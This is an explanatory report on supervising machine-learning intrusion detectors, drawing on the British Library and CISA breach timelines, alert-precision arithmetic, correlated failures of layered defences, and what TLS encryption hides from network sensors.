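# Human oversight of AI-based intrusion detection for rare but severe breaches

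## What intrusion detection does and what it means to supervise it

Intrusion detection means monitoring computers and networks for signs that someone is breaking into them or misusing them. An intrusion detection system, or detector, is software that does this automatically and raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. Detectors make mistakes, so organisations employ analysts to examine the alerts and work out what, if anything, has happened. Analysts usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. Many detectors now use machine learning to learn from data what normal or suspicious activity looks like, whereas older ones relied on rules that people wrote. Supervising such a system means deciding which alerts a person must judge and which actions the software may take by itself.

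A detector works alongside other defences, such as firewalls and encryption. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a firewall as a device or program that controls traffic between networks with different levels of security. It typically sits between an organisation's own network and the internet. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Detectors exist largely because intruders can get past both. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the firewall passes the connection as a permitted one, and the system may decrypt files for the intruder as it would for the account's real owner.

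### An intrusion from entry to sabotage

In October 2023 a criminal gang attacked the British Library, the UK's national library. *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), the library's report, gives a timeline of the attack, with some events timed to the minute.

Investigators found the first unauthorised access on a server that let outside contractors and administrators work remotely. A firewall and antivirus software protected the server, but it did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. The British Library thinks the attackers probably stole or guessed the password of an administrator account, and that the lack of a second check probably helped them. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, blamed the attack's escalation directly on the lack of multi-factor authentication in its *Statement on British Library’s 2023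 ransomware attack* (2025).

The intruders were on the network by 23:29 on 25 October and had begun to move around it by 23:32. The Library's monitoring system automatically blocked the suspicious activity at 00:21, and its alert reached the IT security manager at 01:15. The manager extended the block beyond its pre-set expiry, ran a vulnerability scan that found nothing, watched the activity log, and passed the matter to the infrastructure team at 07:00. That team analysed the logs in detail, found nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account later that day.

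About 48 hours after the alert, at 01:30 on 28 October, 440 gigabytes of data left the network. The attackers took about 600 gigabytes in all, partly by searching for file names that contained words such as "passport". They also encrypted or destroyed much of the Library's server infrastructure, which did the most lasting damage. The Library recognised a major incident at 07:35, when a member of the technology team could not get onto the network.

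The firewall limited the ways in, but it could not distinguish a thief with a valid password from a contractor. The British Library believes that extra encryption protected its copy of the electoral roll. The monitoring system reacted within an hour, but the people who reviewed the alert had most of a day to investigate and concluded that nothing was wrong. The Library now regards that first intrusion as reconnaissance for the main attack. Its investigators never established the exact point of entry, so it is unknown whether keeping the account blocked would have prevented the theft. The Library recommends an in-depth security review after even the smallest sign of intrusion, which is sensible for an organisation with few alerts but unworkable for one with thousands a day.

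CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes an intrusion at a large federal agency where staff missed an early alert. On 11 July 2024, attackers got into an internet-facing server through a software flaw that had been public for 11 days. From there they moved to a web server and then to a database server. On 15 July the agency's detector flagged one of the attackers' tools on the first server, but nobody at the agency noticed the alert. The web server had no such protection. The SOC started an investigation only on 31 July, 16 days after the missed alert, when further alerts on the database server led it to isolate that machine. The Library also had a correct alert early on, but its staff examined the alert and misjudged it.

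### How a detector recognises an attack

The standard definitions come from Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a handbook from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but later retired the draft unfinished. The handbook's basic vocabulary has held up better than its descriptions of products.

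Signature detection matches activity against descriptions of known attacks. A signature might specify an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe", which are the marks of one known piece of malicious software. The method is very effective against known threats, but small changes can defeat it. If an attacker renames the attachment "freepics2.exe", the email no longer matches the signature.

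Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a learned profile of normal behaviour. The software builds this statistical profile by observing a network, a user or a machine for a training period, typically days and sometimes weeks. The profile might record that web traffic normally takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the network's edge during working hours. If the share rises far above that, the software raises an alert. The method is attractive largely because it can detect attacks that nobody has seen before.

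Unusual activity is not necessarily malicious. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, it will look like an anomaly when it does. A detector can also miss an attack. If its profile of normal activity is continuously updated, an attacker can start with very small amounts of malicious activity and increase them slowly, so that the profile comes to include the attack as normal. Analysts also often find it hard to work out why an anomaly detector raised a particular alert, which makes the alert harder to check.

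A detector's position matters as well as its method. A network-based detector examines traffic between machines, while a host-based detector runs on a single computer and can access its files, programs and logs. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from a US non-profit research organisation, rates data from individual computers as generally more informative than network traffic for detecting and confirming intrusions. The federal agency's unprotected web server left a blind spot in this host-level data.

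### Counting right and wrong alerts

For each case that a detector examines, there either is an attack or there isn't, and the detector either raises an alert or stays silent. That makes four outcomes. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 login sessions, of which 20 are attacks (the numbers are invented):

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 18 true positives | 2 false negatives | 20 |
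| **Harmless** | 49 false positives | 931 true negatives | 980 |
| **Total** | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of examined cases that are attacks, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Three other rates describe how the detector performed.

- The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alert: 18 / 20 = 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert: 49 / 980 = 5%.
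- Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks: 18 / 67, or about 27%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. In this example, almost three quarters of the alerts are wrong, although people may take a false positive rate of 5% to mean that 95% are right. Analysts experience precision because they work through the 67 alerts and never see the 931 quiet sessions. With the same detector, precision would be even lower if attacks made up less than 2% of sessions, as they normally do.

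Tuning cannot remove both kinds of error. Scarfone and Mell explain that, in most cases, a setting that produces fewer false negatives produces more false positives. Many organisations accept the extra false positives in order to miss fewer attacks, and their analysts spend more time reviewing alerts as a result.

The same four outcomes apply to the analyst's verdict. At the British Library, the detector produced a true positive, but the staff's verdict on it was a false negative. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines the false positive rate using the labels that analysts assign. It adds an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. The federal agency's alert of 15 July was uninvestigated in this sense. Both cases would count as successes in a detection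 rate that measured only the software.

Definitions of a true positive also differ. If an attacker tries a thousand passwords and none works, the detector is right to call this an attack, but no harm follows. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre. It separates such failed attempts from successful attacks and from "benign triggers", where the detector correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Failed attempts made up at least 27% of the alerts and benign triggers 49%. The commercial SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules, counts an alert as a true positive only if it leads to an incident report, and it files one only when at least one step of an attack has succeeded. By that standard, correctly detecting a failed attack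 lowers a detector's measured precision. Precision figures from two organisations may therefore not be comparable.

### From alert to action

An intrusion detection system monitors activity and reports what it finds. An intrusion prevention system can also try to stop what it finds by cutting a connection, blocking an account or address, rewriting the firewall's rules, or stripping an infected attachment from an email and delivering the rest. The difference is often a matter of configuration. Administrators can usually switch off the preventive features, and *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) notes that they can usually do so separately for each type of alert. An organisation can therefore let its software block password guessing automatically but only report a suspicious database query.

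Analysts similarly have two tasks, triage and containment. Triage is deciding which alerts to close, investigate or escalate. Containment is limiting an attack, for example by blocking an address or isolating a computer from the network. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert, an intruder stays inside the network. Wrongly isolating a server may stop a hospital's bookings or a shop's payments, which people notice immediately. Containment sometimes comes before triage, as when the British Library's software contained the suspicious activity 54 minutes before its alert reached anyone.

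Ndichu and colleagues describe how larger SOCs divide the work into tiers. Tier 1 analysts do the first triage, tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and search for intruders that no alert has revealed. Their central tool is a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs and alerts from many sources in one place. Many organisations have simpler arrangements. In MITRE's catalogue of arrangements, small businesses often treat security as an extra duty for staff with other jobs, some organisations hire an outside provider, and a few countries run national centres. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had nine people monitoring thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. Teams of two to ten people are among the most common.

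SOCs also vary in how much authority they have. MITRE recommends a written charter, signed by executives, that sets out what a SOC may do. Without something like this, an analyst who is quite sure that a server is compromised may still have to find someone with the power to disconnect it.

### Three modes of supervision

The most convenient terms for dividing decisions between people and software come from outside security. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), distinguishes three degrees of human involvement.

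With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. If a detector flagged a database server as compromised and recommended isolating it, the server would stay connected until an analyst agreed. The framework also requires the system to give the person enough information for an informed decision. An anomaly alert that no one can explain does not meet this requirement, and it makes approval a formality.

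With a human over the loop (some writers say "on the loop"), the system acts by itself and a person monitors it and can adjust it, stop it or take over. Automatic blocking of suspicious addresses is an example if an analyst watches the blocks and can lift them. The British Library's arrangement was close to this. Its software imposed the block, the manager lengthened it, and the infrastructure team ended it. The case shows that the power to override can reduce safety, because people used it to remove a restriction that the software had rightly imposed.

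When a human is out of the loop, the system acts and no person can override it. For example, an unattended spam filter deletes or diverts messages without anyone reviewing the individual decisions. A recipient may later recover a message from the junk folder, but that corrects the result after the filter has already acted.

Which label applies depends heavily on the surrounding staff, as the supercomputing centre shows. Since 2020, a tool there has handled some alerts without human involvement, for instance by blocking the addresses concerned in real time. It would count as human-over-the-loop if an analyst monitored its blocks and could reverse them, and as human-out-of-the-loop if no one could.

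The PDPC wrote its framework for AI decisions in general, such as product recommendations and medical diagnoses, and explicitly excluded the risk of catastrophic failure from cyber-attacks on organisations that depend heavily on AI. It bases the choice of a mode of oversight mainly on the probability and severity of harm, but adds that human approval has to be feasible, which it is not in high-speed financial trading. Getting approval in time can also be difficult in security. The British Library's intruders were moving around the network three minutes after the first trace of them, late on a Wednesday night, and few organisations could have found a person to approve anything in that time.

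Letting the software act saves time, but asking a person first can prevent the harm of wrongly shutting down a working system. The rarity of real attacks complicates both arguments. Yang and colleagues counted 11 successful attacks over four years at a centre whose analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. A severe breach may come once in several years, and the analyst on duty will have spent the years before it closing alerts that turned out to be harmless. This leaves the question of who should decide about each alert and who may act on it.

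## How learned detectors work alongside firewalls

Who should judge an alert depends partly on its contents, which several steps shape before an analyst reads it. In a hypothetical case, a company's file server opens an encrypted connection to an online storage provider at 02:00 and sends 40 gigabytes in under an hour. This could be the nightly backup or an intruder copying the company's files.

### From connection to alert

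The connection first reaches the firewall. In its basic form, a firewall compares a connection's addresses, protocol and port number (which identifies the service it is for) with a list of rules, and permits or drops it. This company's rules let its servers open encrypted web connections to any outside address, at any hour, and transfer any amount of data, so the firewall permits this one.

A sensor then records the traffic that passes. It can examine individual packets, the small units in which networks carry data, but on a busy link this takes a lot of computing power. Many networks therefore summarise each connection in a flow record, which lists its addresses, ports, start time, duration and size. *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection* (Husák, Manoj and Kumar, 2024), a critique from the viewpoint of network operators, recommends flow records as the input for learned detectors because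 most large networks already collect them. Flow records are also available when encryption hides the content.

Next, software turns the record into features, the numbers the model takes as input. For the 02:00 connection, these might be the bytes sent, the ratio of bytes sent to bytes received, the hour, and the number of earlier connections to the same destination. Husák and colleagues complain that researchers often use every feature in a public dataset without checking whether a live network could supply it. KDD '99, an old but still popular dataset, includes counts of login attempts. A network sensor can rarely read these now that most traffic is encrypted, so an organisation would have to collect logs from the target machine and match them to the flows. Other features, such as the number of connections that share a source, are easy to define but hard to compute at the speed of a busy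 link.

The model combines the features into a score from 0 to 1. A connection that scores 0.87 raises an alert if the threshold is 0.80, but not if it is 0.90. The score ranks connections by how suspicious they look, so a score of 0.87 does not mean an 87% chance of an attack.

The last step is to group related results. An attacker who scans a network for open machines can generate thousands of flow records, and a separate alert for each would overwhelm the analyst. Most published detectors only label individual records, so, as Husák and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many alerts they would raise in daily use. The critique praises one exception, Slips, an open-source system from the Czech Technical University in Prague. Slips combines several models with other evidence and raises an alert only when enough evidence has accumulated.

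### Two models, one connection

A supervised classifier learns from examples labelled "attack" or "harmless". One common design is the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. If most large night-time transfers in the training examples were data thefts, the tree will give the 02:00 connection a high score.

An anomaly model learns from the network's own traffic, on the assumption that nearly all of it is harmless. An isolation forest, for example, repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to separate each connection from the rest. An unusual connection takes few splits to isolate, so it gets a high anomaly score. A backup that has run every night for months gets a low score because the data contains many connections almost identical to it, and separating it from them takes many splits.

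The two models would probably react to variants of the connection as follows.

| What happens at 02:00 | Supervised classifier | Anomaly model |
|---|---|---|
| The usual nightly backup | Alert (wrong) | No alert (right) |
| The first backup to a new provider | Alert (wrong) | Alert (wrong) |
| An intruder sends files to an unfamiliar address | Alert (right) | Alert (right) |
| An intruder sends files to the usual backup provider | Alert (right) | No alert (wrong) |

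The mistake in the top row also happens with newer tools. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a SOC manager's account of a large language model that kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as data theft. An engineer can stop such alerts by adding an exception for the backup provider. But then the classifier raises no alert in the bottom row either, and both models miss the same theft.

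The models also need different training data. Nobody can reliably label the attacks in live traffic, so developers train classifiers on prepared datasets, which contain a limited range of attacks and little of a real network's background traffic. An anomaly model can train on the live network, but it cannot name the type of attack. A classifier could, but Husák and colleagues note that many only separate attacks from harmless traffic, so the analyst still doesn't learn the type. They suggest training a separate model for each type of attack. Operators could then switch off any model that performs badly, although running many models takes more computing power.

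### Watching and blocking

A passive sensor examines a copy of the traffic, so the network is unaffected if the sensor is slow or fails, but the sensor cannot stop anything by itself. An inline sensor sits in the path of the traffic, as a firewall does, and can drop a connection before it reaches its destination. However, it delays legitimate traffic when it runs slowly and blocks legitimate traffic that it mistakes for an attack.

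Snort and Suricata are two open-source detectors that work from written rules. The first word of each rule sets the action, such as raising an alert, dropping the packet or logging it (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022, *Ruling the Rules*). An engineer can therefore turn a warning into a block by changing that word, provided that the sensor is inline.

A passive detector can still block traffic indirectly by sending a suspicious address to the firewall, which then adds a "deny" rule above the rule that would have let the traffic through.

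In the 02:00 example, such a rule might come too late. If the sensor produces its flow record only when the connection closes, the 40 gigabytes will have left the network before the model calculates a score. The rule would then stop a second transfer only if the intruder used the same address again. If the intruder had sent the files to the company's usual backup provider, the rule would also block the real backup.

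Automatic blocking needs a stricter threshold than alerting. According to Husák and colleagues, practitioners who want to block attackers automatically often set the threshold to eliminate false positives, however many attacks they then miss. They accept the missed attacks because a wrong block can do harm, including to the security team's reputation. Developers usually train learned detectors to catch as many attacks as possible, so connecting these detectors to a firewall is risky. One compromise is to use two thresholds on the same score, for instance 0.80 for an alert and 0.99 for a block.

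### Why SOCs still rely on written rules

Around 2000, industry reports predicted the end of signature detection. Vermeer and colleagues later studied a security provider that monitored hundreds of networks and found that it still depended on about 130,000 rules. These had raised more than 62 million alerts, and analysts thought 1.2% of the alerts were worth a closer look. Just 0.5% of the rules produced over 80% of the alerts, and most rules never produced any.

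More recent research finds much the same. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) call Suricata the de facto standard for network detection. The commercial SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* used about 290,000 rules, which raised some 30 million alerts in 390 days and helped to detect 42 incidents. Seven of those incidents triggered rules that were at most a week old, and another ten triggered only rules that had not been updated for more than two years. A well-written rule can also catch attacks other than the one it was written for. One of the old rules, last changed in 2014, described the web addresses generated by Zeus, a botnet (network of hijacked computers), and it caught a different infection that generated its addresses in a similar way.

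Rules are also easy for people to work with. An alert from a rule shows which attack the rule describes, and an engineer can edit the rule or switch it off. Husák and colleagues accept that learned detectors catch more attacks, but argue that they require too much expert labour and are hard to adjust. Models also lose accuracy as networks and attacks change, and the researchers could find no long-term measurements showing whether operators should retrain them monthly or yearly. They base their argument on published work and conversations with experts, not on a field trial. They also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that nearly all the projects on learned intrusion detection could process only prepared datasets, not live traffic. Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues (2024), in *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection*, add privacy and poor usability to these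 obstacles.

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations about language models between January 2025 and April 2026. About half could imagine a language model finding anomalies in logs by itself, but they doubted it was feasible. One objected that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms". Another pointed to the cost of feeding millions of log entries a day into a model. All 25 had used language models, and many liked them for writing reports and summarising news of threats, so unfamiliarity does not explain their reluctance. However, some of the interviews are nearly two years old and concern models that newer ones have since surpassed.

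Many SOCs use learned tools, usually alongside the rules or after them. Several commercial products use machine learning for anomaly detection, and *Ruling the Unruly* describes tools that classify, rank or group alerts after the rules have fired. Tools that process alerts in this way can save analysts time, but they cannot detect an attack that matched no rule.

The best argument for learned detection is that rules can only catch attacks someone has written a rule for. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a test in which Suricata and a learned detector examined the same recording of botnet traffic from 2011. The learned detector caught all of the malicious traffic. Suricata raised no alerts, though it would have caught the traffic with a suitable rule. The test covered only one botnet, and the paper notes that a fully blind test would need training data with no statistical overlap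 with the recording.

People who write rules and people who train models face a similar problem, because both work from limited samples. Teuwen and colleagues held workshops in which 60 participants wrote 3,146 valid Suricata rules for four attack scenarios. Participants could check their rules against a few visible tests, and the researchers also ran hidden tests with newer or rarer traffic. The rules often failed to generalise beyond the visible tests. Experience made little difference, though only three experts from a working SOC took part.

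Some designs combine the two methods. *A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (2026) reviews one in which Suricata's rules run before an isolation forest. Running the rules first reduced detection time and computing load without reducing accuracy. Husák and colleagues suggest letting AI write rules for an ordinary detector, which would leave the rest of the system unchanged. Thurner and colleagues interviewed a security engineer who had tried this with a language model. The engineer reported that the model mixed things up because it lacked knowledge of the products involved.

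### Why two layers do not simply multiply

Organisations add a second layer of defence hoping it will catch what the first one misses. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% (10% of 10%) will escape both. But the misses may well be related. *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth* (Boggs, Du and Stolfo, 2014) describes a pessimistic case in which a firewall, a detector and an antivirus program all catch the same easy attacks and miss the rest, so the three together protect the organisation no better than one would.

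The formula for this comes from software reliability research, where Eckhardt and Lee modelled why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies it to a pair of intrusion detection systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses it for AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it.

For each possible attack x, let a(x) be the chance that layer A misses it and b(x) the chance that layer B does. Assume that, for any one attack, chance failures in A and B are independent. Both layers then miss attack x with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaging over all the attacks that might arrive gives:

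> P(both miss) = average of a(x) × b(x) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance measures whether the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If it is zero, the share of attacks that escape both is the product of the two miss rates. If it is positive, more attacks escape than that, and if it is negative, fewer do.

Suppose that each layer misses 1,000 of 10,000 attacks. Suppose also that 500 attacks defeat both layers for some shared reason, and that misses among the other 9,500 are independent. Each layer then misses 500 of those 9,500, or 1 in 19, so both layers miss 1 in 361 of them, or about 26 attacks.

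| | Attacks | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defeat both layers** | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| **All others** | 9,500 | 500 | 500 | 26 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 526 |

About 5.3% of all attacks escape, more than five times the 1% that independence predicts. The covariance makes up the difference of 4.3 percentage points. (The figure of 5.3% appears twice only because the shared misses are exactly half of each layer's total.)

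Suppose a company places a detector behind its firewall. The detector misses 10% of all attacks, but it misses 526 of the 1,000 that get past the firewall, or 53%. If the company tested the detector on a general mix of attacks, it would greatly overestimate the detector's value behind the firewall.

Improving each layer separately would barely help. If both layers became perfect against the 9,500 ordinary attacks, the number escaping would fall only from 526 to 500. Halving the number of attacks that defeat both layers would stop about 250. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about safety barriers, that even a fairly small shared cause can account for most of the chance that they all fail.

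Stolen passwords are one shared cause, since they can get an intruder past both the firewall and the detector. The exception for the backup provider would be another. Ghanem argues that AI systems from different vendors can also share blind spots if they build on the same model or the same public training data. Even without such links, the covariance is usually positive because some cases are hard for every system. In an experiment that Ghanem cites, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

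*Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013), a report for the testing company NSS Labs, found the same pattern in firewalls, intrusion prevention systems and antivirus products, with a significant correlation in what they missed. According to the trade news site SecurityWeek, the tests covered 37 products and 1,711 exploits, which are techniques for attacking software flaws. No single product caught every exploit, and only 3% of 606 pairs did. NSS Labs said that people who ignore the correlation can exaggerate the benefit of layering products "by orders of magnitude". The company had an interest in this conclusion because it recommended its own tests as the remedy. The products tested are also long out of date.

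A buyer can use the formula to choose detectors that complement each other. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the two best detectors may not make the best pair, and recommend measuring misses separately for each type of attack. Suppose that half of all attacks are password attacks and half are malware, and that each detector misses 20% of one type and none of the other, so each misses 10% of attacks overall. The pair misses 2% of attacks if both detectors are weak against malware, but none if one is weak against malware and the other against password attacks.

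Algaith, Elia and colleagues (2017), in *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems*, measured this for one type of attack on three web applications. They tested all 36 pairs of nine detector configurations. When an alert from either detector was enough, the detection rate was about 60% higher on average than for single detectors, but the share of harmless requests that passed without an alert fell by about 10%. When both detectors had to agree, the gains and losses were roughly reversed. The best pairs combined detectors in different places, such as one watching the network and one watching the database. Some of these pairs caught more attacks with no extra false positives, but the experiment included only 222 harmless actions. A real network handles millions, so a false positive rate too small to show up in the experiment could still produce thousands of alerts.

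An analyst who reviews only alerts is not a second layer in this sense, because the analyst never sees the attacks that the detector missed. If the detector misses 10% of attacks and the analyst wrongly closes 10% of the true alerts, 19% of attacks go unanswered. To catch the attacks that the detector missed, someone also has to search the traffic that raised no alert. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the detector's result before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

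## What encryption hides from a detector

When the file server in the earlier example sent 40 gigabytes at 02:00, the detector judged the connection mainly by its size, timing and destination, because the contents were encrypted. Encryption protects a company's files as they cross the internet, but it also prevents a detector on the network from reading the commands an intruder sends to a hijacked server or the files the server sends back.

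Most web traffic now uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". Over 93% of the pages loaded in Chrome in October 2024 were encrypted, according to a Google figure cited in *SoK*, a review of research on classifying encrypted traffic (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025). An organisation therefore can't treat encryption itself as suspicious.

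### What a sensor can still read

Suppose the 02:00 connection uses TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol. The file server and the storage provider exchange three short packets to open the connection. The file server then sends a ClientHello message, typically about 600 bytes long, which lists the encryption methods it supports and normally names the website it wants. The provider answers with a ServerHello, which states the chosen method. After that, both sides encrypt everything they send, including the provider's certificate, an electronic document that proves its identity. Before TLS 1.3, a sensor could read the certificate too.

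| Stage | A sensor can read | A sensor cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening packets** | Addresses, ports, time | – |
| **ClientHello** | Supported encryption methods, usually the website's name | The name, if the sender encrypts it |
| **ServerHello** | Chosen encryption method | – |
| **Rest of the opening exchange** | Sizes and timing | The provider's certificate |
| **Data** | Sizes, direction and timing | Account names, passwords, commands, files |

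The encrypted data looks random, and if the file server sent the same file twice, the two encrypted versions would differ. TLS does not hide how much data it carries, although either side can pad the data to disguise its length.

A detector could still mistake a theft through the company's usual backup provider for the nightly backup, because the provider's name does not show whose account receives the files.

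The ClientHello also gives some indication of which program sent it, because programs differ in the encryption methods and options they list. A technique called JA3 condenses this list into a short code, called a fingerprint, and JA3S does the same for the server's reply. If a program claims to be a web browser but has a fingerprint that no browser produces, an analyst has reason to look closer. However, *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) notes that attackers can imitate a browser's ClientHello in minutes by editing a configuration file.

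An extension called Encrypted Client Hello also hides the website's name. The sensor can still read the destination address, but a large hosting company may serve thousands of websites from one address. A rule can no longer block a known malicious site by name, and blocking the address would also block the harmless sites that share it. For the 02:00 connection, the analyst might learn only that the files went to some customer of a large hosting company. An organisation can switch the extension off on its own computers, but an intruder's software can still use it.

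### Ways to recover the evidence

The most direct remedy is to decrypt the traffic at a middlebox, a device placed between the organisation's computers and the internet. The middlebox accepts the file server's connection in place of the storage provider, decrypts the data, lets a detector examine it, and sends it to the real provider over a second encrypted connection. The organisation must configure its computers to trust certificates that the middlebox issues. For visitors to the organisation's own website, the middlebox can use the website's certificate instead.

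The detector can then apply its rules to the contents, but anyone who breaks into the middlebox can also read every password and file that passes through it. If the middlebox doesn't check outside certificates properly, it may connect users to an impostor that their own browsers would have rejected. Some programs stop working because they accept only the genuine certificate. Administrators have to exempt these programs from decryption, and an intruder can hide in the exempted traffic. Decryption also takes computing power, and someone has to renew the certificates.

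Another remedy leaves the connection alone and gives a monitor inside the organisation the keys to decrypt a copy of the traffic. With a common way of setting up TLS 1.2 connections, a monitor that held the server's long-term private key could decrypt everything the server had exchanged. Souppaya, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, explain that TLS 1.3 interferes with this because it provides forward secrecy, so someone who breaks into a server cannot decrypt its past connections. The many organisations that had relied on this passive decryption had to choose between keeping TLS 1.2 and finding another way to monitor their traffic.

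Forward secrecy comes from the way the two sides agree on a key. In the classic version of the Diffie–Hellman method, both sides know two public numbers, g and p. The client picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p (written g^a mod p). The server picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

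> (g^b)^a mod p = (g^a)^b mod p = g^(ab) mod p

Both sides derive the encryption key from this result. A sensor can record the two numbers that crossed the network, but no publicly known method is practical for working out the key from them when the numbers are as large as those in real use. The client and server normally pick new secrets for each connection and then discard them, so someone who breaks into either machine later can't steal them.

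An organisation can also use the formula to let its own monitor decrypt traffic. A draft guide from NIST (2023) describes a server that keeps the same Diffie–Hellman key pair for a limited time instead of replacing it at every connection. If the monitor has a copy of the server's secret b, it can read g^a mod p from the network and calculate the same key as the server. But anyone who steals b can also decrypt every connection from that period. Shorter periods limit the damage but give the organisation more keys to distribute and store. Alternatively, the server can send the monitor a separate key for each connection, which produces even more keys to protect.

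NIST (2025) published the final guide, SP 1800-37, in September 2025 and describes the systems in it as proofs of concept. The 2023 draft set out four uses for decrypted traffic, two of which are for security. Triage requires the contents more or less immediately, while forensic work after an attack requires older traffic, which the organisation can keep encrypted until investigators ask for it. NIST's announcement, *Now Available*, limits the guide to application servers in an organisation's own data centres. The guide would not help with the 02:00 upload, because the storage provider controls the receiving server.

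Monitoring on the computer itself avoids the problem, because a program must handle its data in readable form before encrypting it or after decrypting it. A host-based detector on the file server could record which program opened the 02:00 connection, which user started it and which files it read. This would probably be enough to tell the backup from the theft. But the organisation must install and maintain the software on every machine, and printers, visitors' laptops and old equipment often cannot run it. An intruder with administrator access may also be able to switch the detector off or erase its records.

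The remaining option is to leave the traffic encrypted and infer what it contains from its patterns. Many intruders control a hijacked computer through software that contacts their server at regular intervals for instructions, which is known as command-and-control traffic. A short message every 60 seconds, day and night, is recognisable even if nobody can read it. This approach preserves privacy and needs no keys. Researchers have reported very high accuracy for it, but much of that accuracy has not held up under careful testing.

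### How well pattern-based detection survives testing

Wickramasinghe and colleagues counted the encrypted sessions in public traffic datasets that are popular with researchers. In ISCXVPN2016, a common test of classifiers for encrypted traffic, 98.9% of the sessions were unencrypted, as were 94.7% in USTC-TFC2016, which contains malware traffic. A model trained on such data can learn to use contents that proper encryption would hide.

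The researchers then built a new dataset of 120,000 encrypted sessions with 40 websites, and ran 348 experiments on it and on one existing encrypted dataset. They tested two leading models, ET-BERT and YaTC, on ten websites or applications from each dataset, so random guessing would be about 10% accurate. In each experiment, they hid or scrambled some of the information and retrained the model to measure how well it performed without that information.

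| Information available to the model | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything** | 96% | 90% |
| **Everything except addresses and ports** | 51% | 62% |
| **Encrypted contents only** | 12% | 30% |
| **Only the length of the encrypted contents** | 12% | 39% |

The models relied heavily on addresses and port numbers, which may identify a website within one dataset but can change from one day or network to the next. They got no useful information from the encrypted contents except their length. YaTC even did better when the researchers replaced the contents with a constant value, probably because this removed noise. Some earlier papers suggested that models could find patterns in the encrypted data, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute those findings to unencrypted traffic in old datasets. The experiments are only indirect evidence about detecting intruders, since the models had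 to recognise websites and applications rather than attacks.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, studied how researchers split data into training and test sets. If traffic from one computer appears in both sets, a model can recognise the computer instead of the kind of traffic. When the team raised the share of such computers from 0 to 100%, accuracy rose by 32 to 33 percentage points. With addresses and other identifying details hidden, it rose by only about 8 points.

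They also tested three models on traffic from computers that had not appeared in training. YaTC's score fell from 99 to 75 out of 100 on the malware collection, and from 78 to 23 on ISCXVPN2016. A company that buys a detector also uses it on computers that were not in the vendor's training data. Even the score of 75 may overstate how well YaTC handles encrypted traffic, because little of the malware collection is encrypted.

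Removing information can also make a model look worse than it is. When Yu and colleagues blanked out the addresses only in the test data, two of the models lost 11 to 13 points. Blanking them out in the training data as well reversed nearly all of this loss. The unfamiliar format had caused most of the drop, and the models could perform nearly as well without the addresses. *SoK* avoids this problem by retraining the models for each experiment.

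*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects. Wang and colleagues searched 19 datasets for shortcuts, meaning details that predict the right answer in a dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. One example is the TCP window size, the amount of data a computer is ready to receive, which varies with the quality of the network. Hiding addresses and ports consistently reduced accuracy, but often only slightly. On one encrypted dataset, a model's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 97.3%. Hiding other suspect details had mixed effects and sometimes improved accuracy. The paper concludes that a detail may be a harmful shortcut on one network and useful evidence on another. However, Wang and colleagues divided their data by connection, so the same computers could appear in both training and testing. That overlap inflated the scores in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

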